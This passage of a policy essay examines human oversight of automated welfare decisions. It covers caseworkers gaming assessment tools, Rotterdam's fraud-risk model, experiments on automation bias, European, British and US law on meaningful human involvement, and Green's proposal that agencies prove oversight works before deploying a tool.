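*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) gives several reasons for the practice. Caseworkers feared that foster parents would give up a child, who might then have to move repeatedly. They also thought the basic payment was too low. Sometimes they anticipated a need that the form could not record, because it covered only the previous 30 days. Staff raised one child's scores in advance because the child had a mental health crisis every year around the holidays, and a foster parent had to stop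 working to provide full-time care.

These reasons are sympathetic, but the practice also rewarded foster parents who bargained. One supervisor described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next. New caseworkers learned from experienced colleagues how to raise scores without attracting attention. As a result, the records stopped reflecting the children's needs, and the tool sent some children to services they did not need.

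The agency had also developed its own tool, Seven Essential Ingredients, which most interviewees preferred. A team discussed each child, scored seven areas together and used the scores to plan support. The agency's leaders refused to combine the scores into a single index because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate it.

The contrast fits the view that caseworkers manipulate a tool when they lack autonomy. But the agency's own tool did not determine anyone's payment, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of money. The two publications also examine the same child welfare system, so the later one does not independently confirm the earlier one.

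Letting supervisors override the payment might have kept the records more accurate. If a supervisor could have approved an extra 200 dollars a month over the holidays, with a written reason, the caseworker would not have needed to exaggerate the child's current symptoms. Australian aged care assessors, who in 2025 lost their power to adjust the tool's result, now have a similar incentive to change their answers.

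### How an opinion can return as a score

A caseworker's opinion can also affect decisions the caseworker knows nothing about. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its source code and its training data. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including subjective assessments by caseworkers, some of which commented on physical appearance.

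The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree applied up to nine tests to a person's data and assigned a value based on the results. The software combined these values into a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some only had to provide documents such as bank statements, while investigators searched the homes of others.

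Suppose a caseworker notes that a claimant looks too well dressed for someone on benefits. If the model has learned to associate such notes with fraud, the claimant's score rises. An investigator who sees both the note and the score may then mistake them for independent warnings.

Counting the same opinion twice can have a large effect. If 5 per cent of claimants commit fraud, the odds that a given claimant has done so are 1 to 19. Suppose the note justifies doubling those odds to 2 to 19, a probability of about 10 per cent. If the score is high only because of the note, the score adds no evidence. An investigator who treats it as independent and doubles the odds again will get 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent.

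Many other details affect a score, so the note would usually account for only part of it. But an investigator who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from a colleague's impression. The claimant cannot tell either, and may never learn that the note exists.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model was also inaccurate. According to the city's evaluation, it was only 50 per cent better at predicting fraud than random selection. If a random selection of 100 people included 10 who had broken the rules, the model's selection would include about 15, and the other 85 would be investigated even though they had not broken the rules. The word "fraud" was also misleading, because the training data did not distinguish deliberate violations from honest mistakes. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after finding bias that it could not remove.

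### Judging a case before seeing the recommendation

A provisional judgement avoids this circularity only if the caseworker forms it without seeing the software's result and the software does not use that judgement as data. The Swiss employment software did not meet the second condition, because its predictions used caseworkers' ratings of each jobseeker's motivation.

*A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* reports a 2026 simulation of welfare eligibility review. The simulation compared reviewers who formed a provisional assessment before seeing the software's recommendation with reviewers who saw the recommendation first. Four open-source language models played the reviewers and made 16,070 decisions over 12 runs, while a mathematical model tracked their attention and their trust in the software.

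Showing reviewers the recommendation before they judged a case lowered the share of errors they corrected in routine cases by 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points, depending on the language model. For example, if reviewers who judged first corrected 60 of 100 errors, those who saw the recommendation first would correct about 17 to 43. Making the software more accurate in routine cases also made reviewers rely on it more in unusual cases, but only if they saw its recommendation first.

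The simulation tested no humans, and the researchers warn against treating its results as estimates of human behaviour. A language model does not worry about a supervisor or get tired at the end of the day. It may also respond to the order of information for reasons that do not apply to people.

Experiments with people give some support to the idea. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Participants also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, that was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half saw it before giving their own judgement, and the others saw it afterwards.

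In the case with wrong advice, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first gave the right answer, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who had already seen the advice. Most of this advantage disappeared when those who judged first were also shown the advice and asked to confirm or change the system's assessment. At that step, 43.2 per cent of them gave the right answer, compared with 34.2 per cent of the other group, and this difference was not statistically significant.

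Few people adopted the system's wrong assessment. Of the 74 who judged first, 10 ended up agreeing with the system and 32 chose "medium", which suggests the advice had made those 32 unsure. A caseworker who has to grant or refuse a benefit has no middle option. The same doubt might lead a caseworker with enough time to phone the claimant, and one who is short of time to accept the recommendation.

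Correct advice also helped. Of the people who saw it before judging, 63.2 per cent were right in both of the first two cases, compared with 35.1 per cent of those who judged without it. An agency that hid good recommendations altogether would therefore lose accuracy.

A second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence and asked people to rate the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the advice wrongly pointed to guilt, people who judged before seeing the advice gave an average rating of 18, while those who had already seen it gave 28. Agudo and colleagues also cite earlier experiments on predicting whether defendants would reoffend or miss court and on choosing healthier meals. In both, people performed better if they made their own judgement before seeing the algorithm's.

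The participants in Agudo's experiments were members of the public. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested people much closer to benefits work, giving 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about food assistance. Some caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question and others saw none, but the study did not vary the order of advice.

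On the questions used to test wrong suggestions, caseworkers without a suggestion were right 38 per cent of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points, while a correct one raised it to 73 per cent. The harm was greatest on easy questions, where wrong suggestions reduced accuracy by about two-thirds. Many of the caseworkers misled on these easy questions would probably have answered correctly on their own. If they had written down an answer first, they would at least have noticed that the chatbot disagreed with them.

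Judging a case before seeing the recommendation also carries a risk, because people may defend their first view, as the child protection teams in Colorado usually did when a risk score surprised them.

The experiments suggest that recording a provisional judgement is better at preserving evidence of disagreement than at protecting the final decision from wrong advice. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 49 of the 74 people who judged first were right before they saw the wrong advice, and 32 were right afterwards. An agency would miss these lost correct judgements if it kept only the final answers. Keeping the provisional answers too would let it send every case in which a caseworker had changed position to a colleague for a second look.

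### Comparing the two stages

The stages give caseworkers different opportunities, and they create different difficulties for claimants and auditors.

| | Before the recommendation | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | The claimant's own account, and documents the claimant can still supply | The file, the recommendation and sometimes the reasons for it |
| Ability to see the consequence | Limited, unless the caseworker knows the scoring rules or can run the tool again | Usually clear, because the proposed decision is on the screen |
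| Audit trail | Often only the final answer, without the earlier value or the reason for the change | The recommendation and the decision, if the software logs both |
| Claimant's chance to object | Early, if the claimant can see and correct the answers | Often only after the decision, through a complaint or appeal |
| Consistency | Varies with how caseworkers ask questions and interpret replies | Varies with how much evidence caseworkers require for an override |
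| Room for favouritism | Wide and hard to detect | Wide if overrides are easy, but easier to detect |

Seeing how each answer affects the result can help an honest caseworker notice errors. Nadia's caseworker, for example, may never think of checking the register until the software refuses a woman who earns 400 euros a month. But the same information also lets a dishonest caseworker keep changing answers until the software recommends what the caseworker wants. Sweden's rule of showing only the category makes this harder, because the caseworker cannot see whether a change has brought the person closer to the cutoff.

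Claimants benefit from an early opportunity to object. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that research on human oversight concentrates too much on the official's judgement, and that it matters more whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. Nadia knows best where her son lives, and she could correct the mistake in a minute if she saw the list of household members before the software used it.

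However, early access does not help claimants who cannot see what officials record about them, as in the Polish profiling interviews. Welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not respond to remarks an official had recorded about their appearance unless they knew the remarks existed.

Favouritism is harder to detect at the input stage because there is no recommendation to compare with the caseworker's choice. An agency could instead compare caseworkers with one another, provided it assigns claimants at random. Suppose one caseworker records a serious obstacle to work for 40 per cent of claimants and colleagues record one for 15 per cent. With a few hundred claimants each, chance would not explain such a gap. An auditor could use the comparison to decide whose interviews to examine, although it would not show which caseworkers were right.

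### Is earlier intervention more substantive?

When the problem is a factual error, oversight at the input stage is arguably more substantive than oversight at the output stage. The caseworker is already talking to the claimant, the claimant can still produce a document, and a corrected record can prevent the same mistake in later decisions. At the output stage, a caseworker may have to reopen a file that looks complete and contact a claimant who has already left.

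The claim is weaker for other problems. A caseworker who enters every fact correctly cannot prevent a wrong recommendation if the scoring rule is bad or the tool has no place for an important fact. The Swedish caseworkers could record a jobseeker's work experience but not that the jobseeker spoke poor Swedish. Australian aged care assessors likewise have a lot of influence over the data but no authority over the decision.

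Workers can influence a recommendation through its inputs without exercising substantive oversight. The hurried Polish interviews showed that such influence does not prove anyone examined the case. American child welfare workers knew their cases well but entered scores they did not believe. In Rotterdam, caseworkers helped determine who would be investigated without ever considering whether that person should be.

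### Using both stages

The two stages catch different errors, which is the main argument for combining them. Suppose software would make 100 wrong recommendations, 60 because of wrong data and 40 because of a bad rule. Caseworkers who check the data beforehand would prevent 40 of the data errors but none of the rule errors. If caseworkers catch 30 per cent of the errors that reach them, reviewing the recommendations afterwards would prevent 30 wrong decisions on its own. Doing both would prevent 58, because the later review would catch 18 of the remaining 60.

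The gain would be smaller if the same caseworker did both, since someone who overlooked an outdated address in the interview could easily overlook it again. It would also be smaller if the remaining errors were the difficult ones. Changing the bad rule would prevent all 40 of the errors it causes, which is one reason to involve people in system design, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend.

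For Nadia, a combined process could work as follows:

1. The software shows her the data it has fetched, and she corrects the household list.
2. The caseworker checks her son's contract, updates the record and notes a provisional judgement.
3. The software calculates its recommendation and displays it next to that judgement.
4. If the two disagree, the caseworker looks for the reason, and can correct the data again or override the result.
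5. The log keeps the old and new data, the provisional judgement, each recommendation and the final decision.

The log would let an auditor distinguish a documented correction from a series of unexplained changes that stopped once the recommendation changed. Caseworkers would also be less tempted to enter false answers, because they could override the recommendation in step 4. The process would not remove favouritism, because a caseworker could still record a misleading judgement and a plausible reason for it.

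The extra work is the main obstacle. If a provisional judgement takes two minutes, a caseworker with 40 files a day will spend 80 minutes a day making them. An agency could reduce this by requiring a judgement only when the software proposes a refusal, but caseworkers would soon realise that being asked for one meant the software had proposed a refusal. To hide this, the agency could mix the proposed refusals with an equal number of randomly chosen proposed grants, much as DWP does with requests for Universal Credit advances. Caseworkers would then have to write two provisional judgements for every proposed refusal.

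## What the law counts as human involvement

Most legal rules require less than the five-step process described for Nadia, and they set one of three standards. A presence standard requires an official to take part in the decision, so a signature on Nadia's refusal may be enough. A capability standard also requires the official to have the authority, training and information to change the refusal. A proof-of-performance standard requires the agency to show, with audits or test cases, that its officials catch wrong refusals.

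### How adding a reviewer can remove a protection

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way, as a refusal of income support does. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the article is worded as a right but works as a general ban. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, have the person's explicit consent, or are authorised by EU or national law.

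Welfare agencies rely mainly on authorisation by law, since claimants have no contract with them and can hardly refuse consent when their income is at stake. The authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. German social law, for example, lets agencies issue fully automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case. But agencies must consider relevant facts that a claimant reports and the automated process would miss, such as the departure of Nadia's son.

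The word "solely" creates an incentive to add a reviewer. Suppose two towns use the same software to refuse benefits. The first sends out refusals automatically, so it must have legal authorisation, tell claimants about the automation and provide safeguards. The second pays an official to click "confirm" on every refusal. If that click counts as human involvement, the second town escapes these duties even though its refusals are identical.

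Levitina points out that such a town might not tell claimants about the software, and claimants who don't know about it cannot complain that nobody checked its output. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so agencies must keep personal data accurate, and claimants can ask to see and correct it. Nadia could therefore demand a correction to the household list whether or not an official signed the refusal.

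Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe the same incentive as the GDPR's in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission withdrew in 2025. The proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, so a company could benefit from claiming a "human in the loop" without explaining what that person did. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

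In their guidelines on Article 22, European data protection authorities warn that organisations cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes this warning. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

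The guidelines change the standard from whether a human is present to whether that person is capable of reviewing the decision, but they don't require agencies to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Levitina criticises the GDPR for setting no quality requirements for the human part of a decision. She wants agencies to assess their reviewers' competence and performance in the data protection impact assessment, a risk study that the GDPR already requires for automated decisions. She also wants them to tell people about the software in every case and explain how much the human contributed.

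### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the gap in December 2023 with its ruling in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret. It argued that its clients made the lending decisions.

The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, nobody would have to give her a proper explanation, because the lender did not know how the score worked and the credit agency did not make the final decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

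Under this ruling, how much a caseworker relies on the software matters more than whether the caseworker signed the decision. If a caseworker almost always follows the software, a claimant can argue that the software's output was the real decision. A low override rate could support that argument, but the Court set no threshold.

The ruling does not automatically apply to welfare offices. It concerned a private contract and a score that one company calculated for another. A municipality that runs its own software is responsible for both the calculation and the decision, so a claimant at least knows whom to ask. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied the ruling to the national employment service's profiling tool. It sent the case back to a lower court to examine how far the score determined what counsellors did.

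Fraud flags raise a further difficulty because selecting a claim for a check does not refuse it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch government that agencies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if an official then assesses the case with meaningful human intervention. The agency must first investigate and address the risk of discrimination, then reassess it periodically. An agency that sends flagged cases to officials for a token check would therefore lose the justification for selecting them automatically.

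The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) had trouble meeting this condition. In its response to the authority's findings, it lists three concerns: it might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, it did not regularly investigate possible discrimination, and meaningful human intervention did not always follow selection, or the agency could not yet show that it had. The last point puts the burden of proof on the agency, so a claimant does not have to prove that an official failed to read the file.

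### What regulators mean by meaningful review

The Dutch Data Protection Authority published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The government notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025) explains that the intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

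The consultation draft from March 2025 covers the reviewer, the technology, the work process and how managers govern it. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to judge whether other facts matter. In its example, an algorithm treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. An address field may also be blank because the person's address is protected, which a reviewer could find out by contacting them.

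One of the draft's questions for agencies is whether reviewers can disregard, add to or correct the algorithm's data. Meaningful intervention therefore also covers the data behind a recommendation. Nadia's caseworker would need permission to correct the household record as well as to disagree with the refusal. The authority also sets limits on gathering more data, because asking for more information can burden the claimant and data protection law restricts how much an agency may collect.

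The draft acknowledges that people can find it hard to defend their judgement against a number. In its example, an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities but begins to doubt this when an algorithm scores the applicant 9. A benefits caseworker with a vague sense that a risk score is wrong could have the same difficulty.

Organisations responding to the consultation asked the authority to clarify the guidance's legal status, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. An agency can use the guidance to design a review process, but a court decides what Article 22 means.

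The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests a stricter approach. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which expressly offers no legal interpretation, recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. An agency would plan its oversight as if the system operated on its own, and would gain no exemption by adding a caseworker.

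The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions. Tomas, the invented caseworker whose overrides did more harm than good, would not meet this definition despite having full authority. The definition is close to a performance standard, though no agency has a legal duty to follow it.

To put such oversight into practice, the EDPS draws on six principles from the legal scholar Johann Laux, who starts from the assumption that overseers can be wrong or biased:

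- Agencies justify in writing why they need the system.
- Overseers serve for limited periods or rotate.
- Several people or bodies share the supervision.
- Each body has a narrow mandate.
- People can challenge the oversight in court.
- Agencies publish how the oversight works and what tests of it have found.

The EDPS's advice also covers the data used in a decision. For instance, a welfare system should detect when income records conflict with what a claimant declared, and refer the case to an official instead of making a recommendation from doubtful data.

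### The EU AI Act

Unlike Article 22, the EU's AI Act can apply even when a decision is not solely automated. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person who cannot overturn a system's output does not take the system out of this class.

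However, the Act covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that simply carry out rules written by people. A rule engine like Avola or a points table like Poland's may therefore fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both because it covers automated processing of any kind.

Article 14 of the Act sets requirements for the system's design. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

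- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system safely.

This standard depends on the reviewer's capability. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that regulators will struggle to verify it because they can see whether an agency assigned and trained a reviewer but not whether that person could catch an error. He cites a study of 40 clinicians diagnosing knee injuries, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

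The duty to make staff aware of automation bias has a similar weakness. The system's provider, usually the company that built it, can put a warning on the screen, but the agency sets the caseload. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias.

Article 26 covers the organisations that use the system, which the Act calls deployers. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the article as requiring them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Deployers that control the input data must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. This duty only partly addresses errors in the input data. Nadia's address record is relevant to her household income, and the population register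 may represent the town's residents well, but her entry is still out of date.

Deployers must also tell people about AI-assisted decisions and keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* summary. The duty to inform covers decisions humans make with the software's help, so it closes part of the gap Levitina found in the GDPR. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the assessment must describe the human oversight measures, which shows what an agency intends its reviewers to do but not how many errors they find.

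None of these high-risk duties applies to benefit systems yet. Lawmakers postponed the original date of 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards that providers need would not have been ready, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) reports. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets the following dates for benefit systems that count as high-risk:

| When the agency puts the system into service | When the high-risk rules apply |
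|---|---|
| On or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Before 2 December 2027, with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| Before 2 December 2027, with no significant design change | By 2 August 2030 |

A fraud model that an agency introduces in November 2027 and leaves unchanged could therefore run for almost three years before it had to meet Article 14. The GDPR applies in the meantime, but it may also change. The Commission has proposed new wording for its Article 22 in a separate package of data laws, and Freshfields expects agreement on that package in the first half of 2027.

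### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but later replaced Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect in February 2026. They define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts the idea from the European guidelines into statute. To judge whether involvement was meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Secretary of State can issue regulations that specify what does or does not count.

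The Act also narrowed the general ban, which now covers mainly decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. Other significant automated decisions are lawful if the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Social Security Act 1998 already allows a computer to make benefit decisions on the minister's behalf. A British claimant's protection is therefore often a human review after the decision, which does little to prevent a wrong record from causing a refusal.

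The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that due process requires a state to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their benefits. The person who decides the appeal must be impartial and must not have made the original decision. For food assistance, federal law requires states to use public employees hired on merit to certify households. This is a presence rule, since it specifies who takes part but not how well they must examine a recommendation.

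Federal law is stricter about the data behind a decision. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching records generally cannot cut or refuse a federally funded benefit until it has independently verified the information, notified the person, and given them time to respond. Verification includes confirming how much income was involved, whether the person actually had access to it, and when.

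A rule like this would have exposed the mistake in Michigan's wage averaging, because someone would have had to find out in which weeks each person earned the money. But it applies only to matches that involve federal records, so it may not cover a state that compares its own files. Michigan has since changed its unemployment law so that the agency can no longer find fraud solely because a computer identified a discrepancy. An employee has to examine the facts and independently conclude that the violation was intentional.

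A White House memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, which can include decisions about benefits. Unless they obtain a waiver, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train staff, and provide human oversight and a route to appeal. The memorandum does not directly govern the state agencies that run unemployment insurance and food assistance. Testing a model in advance also does not show whether staff catch its errors.

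| Rule or guidance | What it requires of human involvement | Does it reach the input stage? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, read literally | Presence | No, but other GDPR articles require accurate data |
| European guidelines and the Dutch draft | Capability | The Dutch draft asks whether reviewers can correct data |
| SCHUFA ruling | No strong reliance on the score alone | Indirectly, because calculating the score can count as a decision |
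| EDPS paper, not binding | Improvement in decisions | Yes, it recommends handing over cases with conflicting records |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capability | Partly, through rules on relevant and representative data |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement, or safeguards without it | No |
| US rules on computer matching | Verification of the facts | Yes |
| Michigan's unemployment law | An independent finding of intent | Partly, since an employee must examine the facts |
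| US memorandum M-25-21 | Capability, with tests of the system | Partly, through testing and monitoring |

None of the binding rules in the table sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The American matching rules and Michigan's law come closest to prescribing a check, by naming the facts that someone must establish.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that laws like these rest on an untested assumption about what people can do. He surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms and sorted them by the kind of oversight they called for. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned criminal justice risk tools and the child protection tool in Allegheny County.

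| What the documents emphasise | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting solely automated decisions | 20 | Agencies can avoid the restriction by adding a superficial reviewer |
| Preserving human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms when they should not |
| Requiring meaningful involvement | 7 | The documents do not define it, and its usual components rarely improve decisions |

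The survey did not use a random sample of documents, and it ended before the SCHUFA ruling and the final AI Act. Its numbers therefore show which approaches lawmakers had tried by then, not how common each one is today.

Green's evidence about people comes largely from laboratories, courts and policing, although he acknowledges that Allegheny's staff corrected many of the tool's errors. A later review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson and colleagues cite, supports his doubts. Across more than a hundred studies, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the people and increased it when the people were better. If that holds in benefits offices, improving a tool could make it harder for reviewers to improve on its results.

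His second objection is that weak oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. The Austrian employment service praised its profiling algorithm as objective and precise. When critics pointed out the algorithm's limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency can then credit the software for good results and blame caseworkers for bad ones, even though managers chose the tool and set the conditions for its review.

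Green finds a contradiction in the usual compromise that software may inform a decision but not determine it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that never does. Welfare agencies face the same dilemma when they promise both that a tool will make decisions more consistent and that caseworkers will remain free to ignore it.

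Even if caseworkers reviewed a tool's recommendations perfectly, an agency might still be wrong to use it. A caseworker could correct every miscalculated score in a system that collects far too much information about claimants, and the system would still invade their privacy. People might even criticize the system less because its scores were well reviewed.

### Proving that oversight works before using a tool

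Instead of relying on individual reviewers, Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. The agency first asks whether the use is so unjust that no safeguard could make it acceptable. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
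|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or entirely automated | Human decision by default, with the algorithm only if tests show a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Human decision by default, with the algorithm only if tests show a benefit | Human decision only |

Adding up verified income would probably belong in the top left cell. Choosing which of two jobseekers gets a scarce training place needs far more discretion, so even an accurate forecast would not justify automating the choice.

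If people and software are to work together, Green wants the agency to test them together, not just the software. Developers would first run inexpensive experiments with members of the public, then test the staff who would use the tool. The agency could adopt the tool only if these trials suggested that decisions would improve and that staff could oversee it as expected. The agency would then have to keep monitoring its use, for instance by checking whether overrides differed by race.

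The agency would then publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this process on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Green's first stage requires agencies to show that they can measure the outcome of interest reasonably well. Poland's profiling tool would have had difficulty passing this stage because the Polish ministry had never defined that outcome.

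Green's proposal is the only one here that would make proof of performance a condition for using a tool. It covers the input stage less fully because Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result, which excludes caseworkers choosing answers in an interview. An agency could include them by testing whether different caseworkers enter the same answers for the same claimant.

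### Reasons to keep individual review

Green does not want to remove people from decisions, so the disagreement is partly about what their involvement can achieve. Testing in advance shows how well a tool works across many cases, but not which cases it will get wrong. If an agency tests and approves a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time, the tool will still make about 100 mistakes in 10,000 claims. Someone has to look at Nadia's case to learn that her son has moved out.

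The Dutch authority also argues that algorithms reflect general patterns, while a person can consider circumstances that the designers did not foresee. Green cites Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice needs human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. Green replies that people given an algorithm's advice often fail to weigh it properly against everything else. His reply has less force when a caseworker only needs to look up a missing fact.

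A second reason is dignity. On this view, when a person may lose their income, someone who can understand what the loss would mean should consider their situation, even if the decision stays the same. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and felt dehumanised by them, though he also cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision. The argument from dignity supports only substantive oversight, because an official who confirms a refusal without opening the file has not considered the claimant's situation.

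Individual review also makes someone responsible for explaining the decision. Green and the EDPS both warn that the official can become a scapegoat for faults in the software. One way to avoid this is to hold each person responsible for what they control. Nadia's caseworker could answer for ignoring a rental contract in the file, while managers answered for the outdated register and a caseload that left twelve minutes per claimant. Levitina notes that under the GDPR the organisation remains accountable whoever carries out the review.

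Finally, claimants need a person to appeal to. Levitina argues that when someone contests an automated decision, another automated system could not logically make the final decision. Green objects that appeals place the burden on people already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. His objection is a good reason to prevent more errors beforehand, but people who are still wrongly refused benefits need a remedy.

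His proposal would also take time and money, and the delay could cause harm. Suppose caseworkers get 12 per cent of 10,000 yearly decisions wrong without software and would get 8 per cent wrong with it. Delaying the software for a year of testing would then lead to 400 extra mistakes. If the software instead raised the error rate to 16 per cent, using it untested for a year would cause 400 extra mistakes. An agency cannot know before testing which case applies. A small municipality may be unable to run such trials alone, though several using the same software could share one.
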